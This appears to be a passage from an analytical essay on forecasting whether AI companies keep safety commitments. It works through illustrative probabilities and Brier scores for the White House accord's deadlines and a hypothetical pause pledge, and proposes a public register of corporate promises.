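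Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the company keeps the commitment and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 percent forecast that it will scores .01 if it does and .81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets .25.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. If a company has a 70 percent chance of complying, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of (.7 × .09) + (.3 × .49), or .21. A forecast of 100 percent has an expected score of .30, and a forecast of 50 percent has one of .25.

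Forecasters also score better when they distinguish companies that are likely to keep a commitment from those that aren't. A forecaster who gave every Seoul signatory a 90 percent chance of publishing a framework by the end of 2025 would have scored .31, and one who gave each 60 percent would have scored .235. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to the ten that published and 20 percent to the six that didn't would have scored .04.

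A forecaster can get a low score just because the promises were easy to keep, so the score needs a baseline for comparison. If companies keep 90 percent of a set of promises, forecasting 90 percent for every promise scores .09 without any knowledge of the companies. A more elaborate method is useful only if it scores lower than that.

### The White House accord's first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long and describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino summarizes them:

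- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from gaining access to outside systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
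- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the dates in the table. These dates come from Stan's report of the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | Difficulty in scoring it |
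|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A company could rename a team it already has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | It may not name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Little, since an announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | It may not publish the standards |
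| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check on progress | A company that tries and fails has still "aimed" |

The Semafor report quoted by Political Wire counted four goals with deadlines, so forecasters should list the items they are scoring. The auditors' work itself has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive no findings for a year and still meet every deadline in the table.

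#### The auditor, due on 31 December

All the probabilities here are illustrative. The starting rate is 78 percent. Hiring an auditor is cheap and due within weeks, but it may be new to some of the six. On balance, that justifies one small upward adjustment, to 84 percent. Averaging this with the incentive estimate of 95 percent gives about 90 percent.

The companies have known since 29 September that they would need an auditor, so their lawyers have had about three months to prepare. Four weeks alone would have been a short time to negotiate access to a company's most sensitive systems.

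The chance that the wording survives such a short period is close to 100 percent, so it hardly affects the result. Disclosure matters more. If a company that complies has a 95 percent chance of saying so and a 75 percent chance of naming the auditor, the forecast is 86 percent that the company will announce it has an auditor and 68 percent that it will name the auditor.

The next table changes one assumption at a time to see which matter most for the forecast of a named auditor.

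| Assumption changed (illustrative) | Chance of a named auditor |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Starting rate of 56%, as for the Seoul frameworks | 60% |
| Starting rate of 90%, as for cage-free eggs | 71% |
| Incentive estimate of 70% instead of 95% | 58% |
| 50% chance of naming the auditor | 45% |
| 90% chance of naming the auditor | 81% |

The assumption about disclosure changes the forecast by 36 points, compared with 11 for the choice of reference class. So a forecaster with an hour to spare should use it to find out which of the six companies have named their outside evaluators before.

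News should also change the forecast. None of the deadlines had passed when Stan reported them on 6 December. Suppose 60 percent of the companies that will comply announce it by 20 December, and companies that won't comply announce nothing. If Google has announced nothing by then, its odds of complying fall from 9 to 9 × 0.4, or 3.6, which lowers its chance from 90 percent to 78 percent. A report that it was negotiating with a particular auditor would raise the chance again, probably above 90 percent.

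#### Minimum standards, due on 31 January

The January deadline for control standards is easier to meet and harder to check. A company could do most of the work by collecting rules it already has, and the published wording doesn't specify how strict the minimum must be. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the companies and the White House keep the date and wording unchanged, and a 95 percent chance that a given company complies if they do. The two-stage estimate is .95 × .95, or about 90 percent.

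If a company has a 90 percent chance of complying, and 90 percent of companies that comply say so, the chance of a public claim of compliance is 81 percent. If 40 percent of those that comply publish the standards, the chance that outsiders can read them is 36 percent. People who accept the company's word will therefore probably consider the promise a success, while those who want to read the standards will probably consider it a failure.

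The board meeting is worth forecasting separately. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, said only that the companies "will aim to" hold one, so a forecaster has to choose between predicting whether the committee met and whether the company kept its word.

#### Why six companies aren't six separate tests

If each of the six companies had an independent 90 percent chance of hiring an auditor, there would be a 53 percent chance that all six did and less than a 2 percent chance that three or fewer did. But the outcomes aren't independent, because the companies signed the same text and agreed to the same dates in the same meeting, may be competing for the same few qualified auditors, and can each see whether the others are taking the deadline seriously.

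The six companies also face the same officials. The task force began work in October by telling the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This pressure applies to all six, and it would ease for all of them if the White House lost interest over Christmas.

Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that the pressure continues, in which case each company has a 97 percent chance of complying. If it doesn't continue, each has a 50 percent chance. The average for any one company is still 90 percent, but the chances for the group are different:

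| Result for the group (illustrative) | Independent companies | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| All six comply | 53% | 71% |
| Three or fewer comply | 2% | 10% |

Total success and widespread failure are both more likely than the independent forecast implies. The companies' outcomes have a correlation of about .31 in this example. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent cases:

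6 ÷ [1 + (5 × .31)] = 2.4

Six companies would then provide about as much evidence as two or three independent ones. If all six hire auditors, forecasters should become more confident that the companies will meet the next deadline the White House sets, but only slightly more confident that AI companies keep promises in general.

### Holding back a model while a rival releases one

The second example is an imaginary developer that promises in its safety framework not to release a model that crosses a certain threshold until certain safeguards are ready. The promise has no exception for competitors. The forecaster asks, "If an outside evaluator finds within two years that the company's newest model has crossed the threshold without those safeguards, and a rival has already released a comparable model, will the company hold its model back for three months or until the safeguards are ready, whichever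 comes first?" The question is canceled if the conditions never arise. All the forecasts below are illustrative.

There are only a few past cases for the first stage. Of the six Seoul signatories that METR credited with full conditions for halting, at most two still have a firm promise to stop. Counting two, Laplace's rule gives a rate of (2 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 38 percent, for keeping such a promise. The frameworks weren't all the same age, so this is only a rough rate for a two-year period.

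The second stage has no good reference class. We could start with the 61 percent rate for the 2020 emissions targets, but a long delay to a major product is much more expensive, less familiar and more useful to competitors than most of those targets. If we treat these differences as one very large obstacle, we might divide the odds by 5, which gives a probability of 24 percent.

The estimate from incentives is lower. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay would cost $2 billion and a breach about $300 million, so the company would break its promise unless it cared far more about its reputation or about safety than we assumed. A 10 percent chance of compliance seems reasonable. Weighting the estimates equally gives 17 percent, and the full estimate is 0.38 × 0.17, or about 6 percent.

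A reader could fairly object that this treats managers as indifferent to causing a disaster. An outside evaluator's finding might frighten them or persuade the government to step in, and either could make the second stage much more likely. The next table shows how the result changes with the likelihood of each stage.

| Chance the wording survives (illustrative) | 10% would comply | 20% would comply | 50% would comply |
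|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 70% | 7% | 14% | 35% |

Even the most favorable combination of the two chances is well below 50 percent. The company would be more likely than not to keep its promise only if the two chances multiplied to more than 50 percent, for example if both were above 71 percent. The exact forecast is very uncertain, but the assumptions would have to change a lot to justify relying on the pledge.

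A delay can be more likely than compliance, because a company can drop its pledge and still decide to wait. Suppose it would do so 5 percent of the time after dropping the pledge. The chance of a delay is then (.38 × .17) + (.62 × .05), or about 10 percent. That figure is the relevant one for predicting whether the model will come out, though the chance that the company keeps its word is still 6 percent.

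The length of the delay also matters. If the cost rises steadily with time, a two-week delay in this example would cost about $300 million, roughly the same as a breach, and the company might well accept it. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were about that short, so they are better evidence about brief delays than about long ones.

### Using earlier predictions and markets

We can compare some predictions about AI companies' commitments with what happened. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard inconvenient frameworks, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge fits that prediction. But they gave no probability or date, so we can't calculate a Brier score. If they had given an 80 percent chance that a leading developer would withdraw a pause pledge by the end of 2026, they would have scored .04.

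Karnofsky's doubt that a safety policy would ever make a leading company pause on its own has a similar problem. OpenAI paused twice later in 2026, but those pauses count against him only if they were significant and OpenAI's policy caused them. His wording doesn't settle either point.

Prediction markets avoid part of this problem because a contract needs a rule for settling it. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70 percent chance. If there is a market on the promise, a forecaster can average its price with the other estimates. The forecaster needs to read the settlement rule first, since a contract on whether a company "announces" an auditor may depend on a different event from the one promised. Prices in markets with few traders can also be badly wrong for long periods, particularly if the contract won't pay out for years.

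### A public register of commitments

Anyone could test this procedure with a public register that recorded promises when companies made them. METR's list of frameworks and the Midas Project's tracking of policy changes already supply some of the material. Each entry would need:

- the exact wording, an archived copy and the date
- the deadline or the condition that makes the promise apply
- a rule for settling the outcome, including how to treat silence
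- an estimate, made in advance, of what compliance would cost
- dated forecasts, with the reasons for them
- every later revision
- the outcome by the first wording and by the latest one

The estimate of how much a company must sacrifice to keep a promise is meant to stop people from deciding afterward that any promise it kept required little sacrifice. The register should include routine promises as well as famous ones, and record what similar companies did without promising anything.

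For each promise, forecasters could publish three forecasts, based on the starting rate alone, incentives alone and the full procedure. After a few years, they could compare the forecasts' Brier scores. If the starting rate did as well as the full procedure, forecasters could skip the adjustments. If incentives alone did best, the wording of a promise would deserve much less attention than it gets.

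Suppose the full procedure gives each of 25 unrelated promises an 80 percent chance of being kept. We would expect companies to keep about 20, give or take 2. If they kept only 15, the procedure would probably be overconfident. But promises in the same accord are related, so we might need 60 or more real promises to get as much evidence as 25 unrelated ones would provide. Pause pledges apply so rarely that the register might never contain enough of them for this test, and forecasts about them would still depend mainly on judgment.

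A register might also change the behavior it measures, since companies may work harder to keep a promise when they know someone is tracking it. Its managers could test this by choosing half of the promises at random and, a month before each deadline, writing to the company to ask about its plans. If companies kept those promises more often than the others, the letters would be the likely reason.
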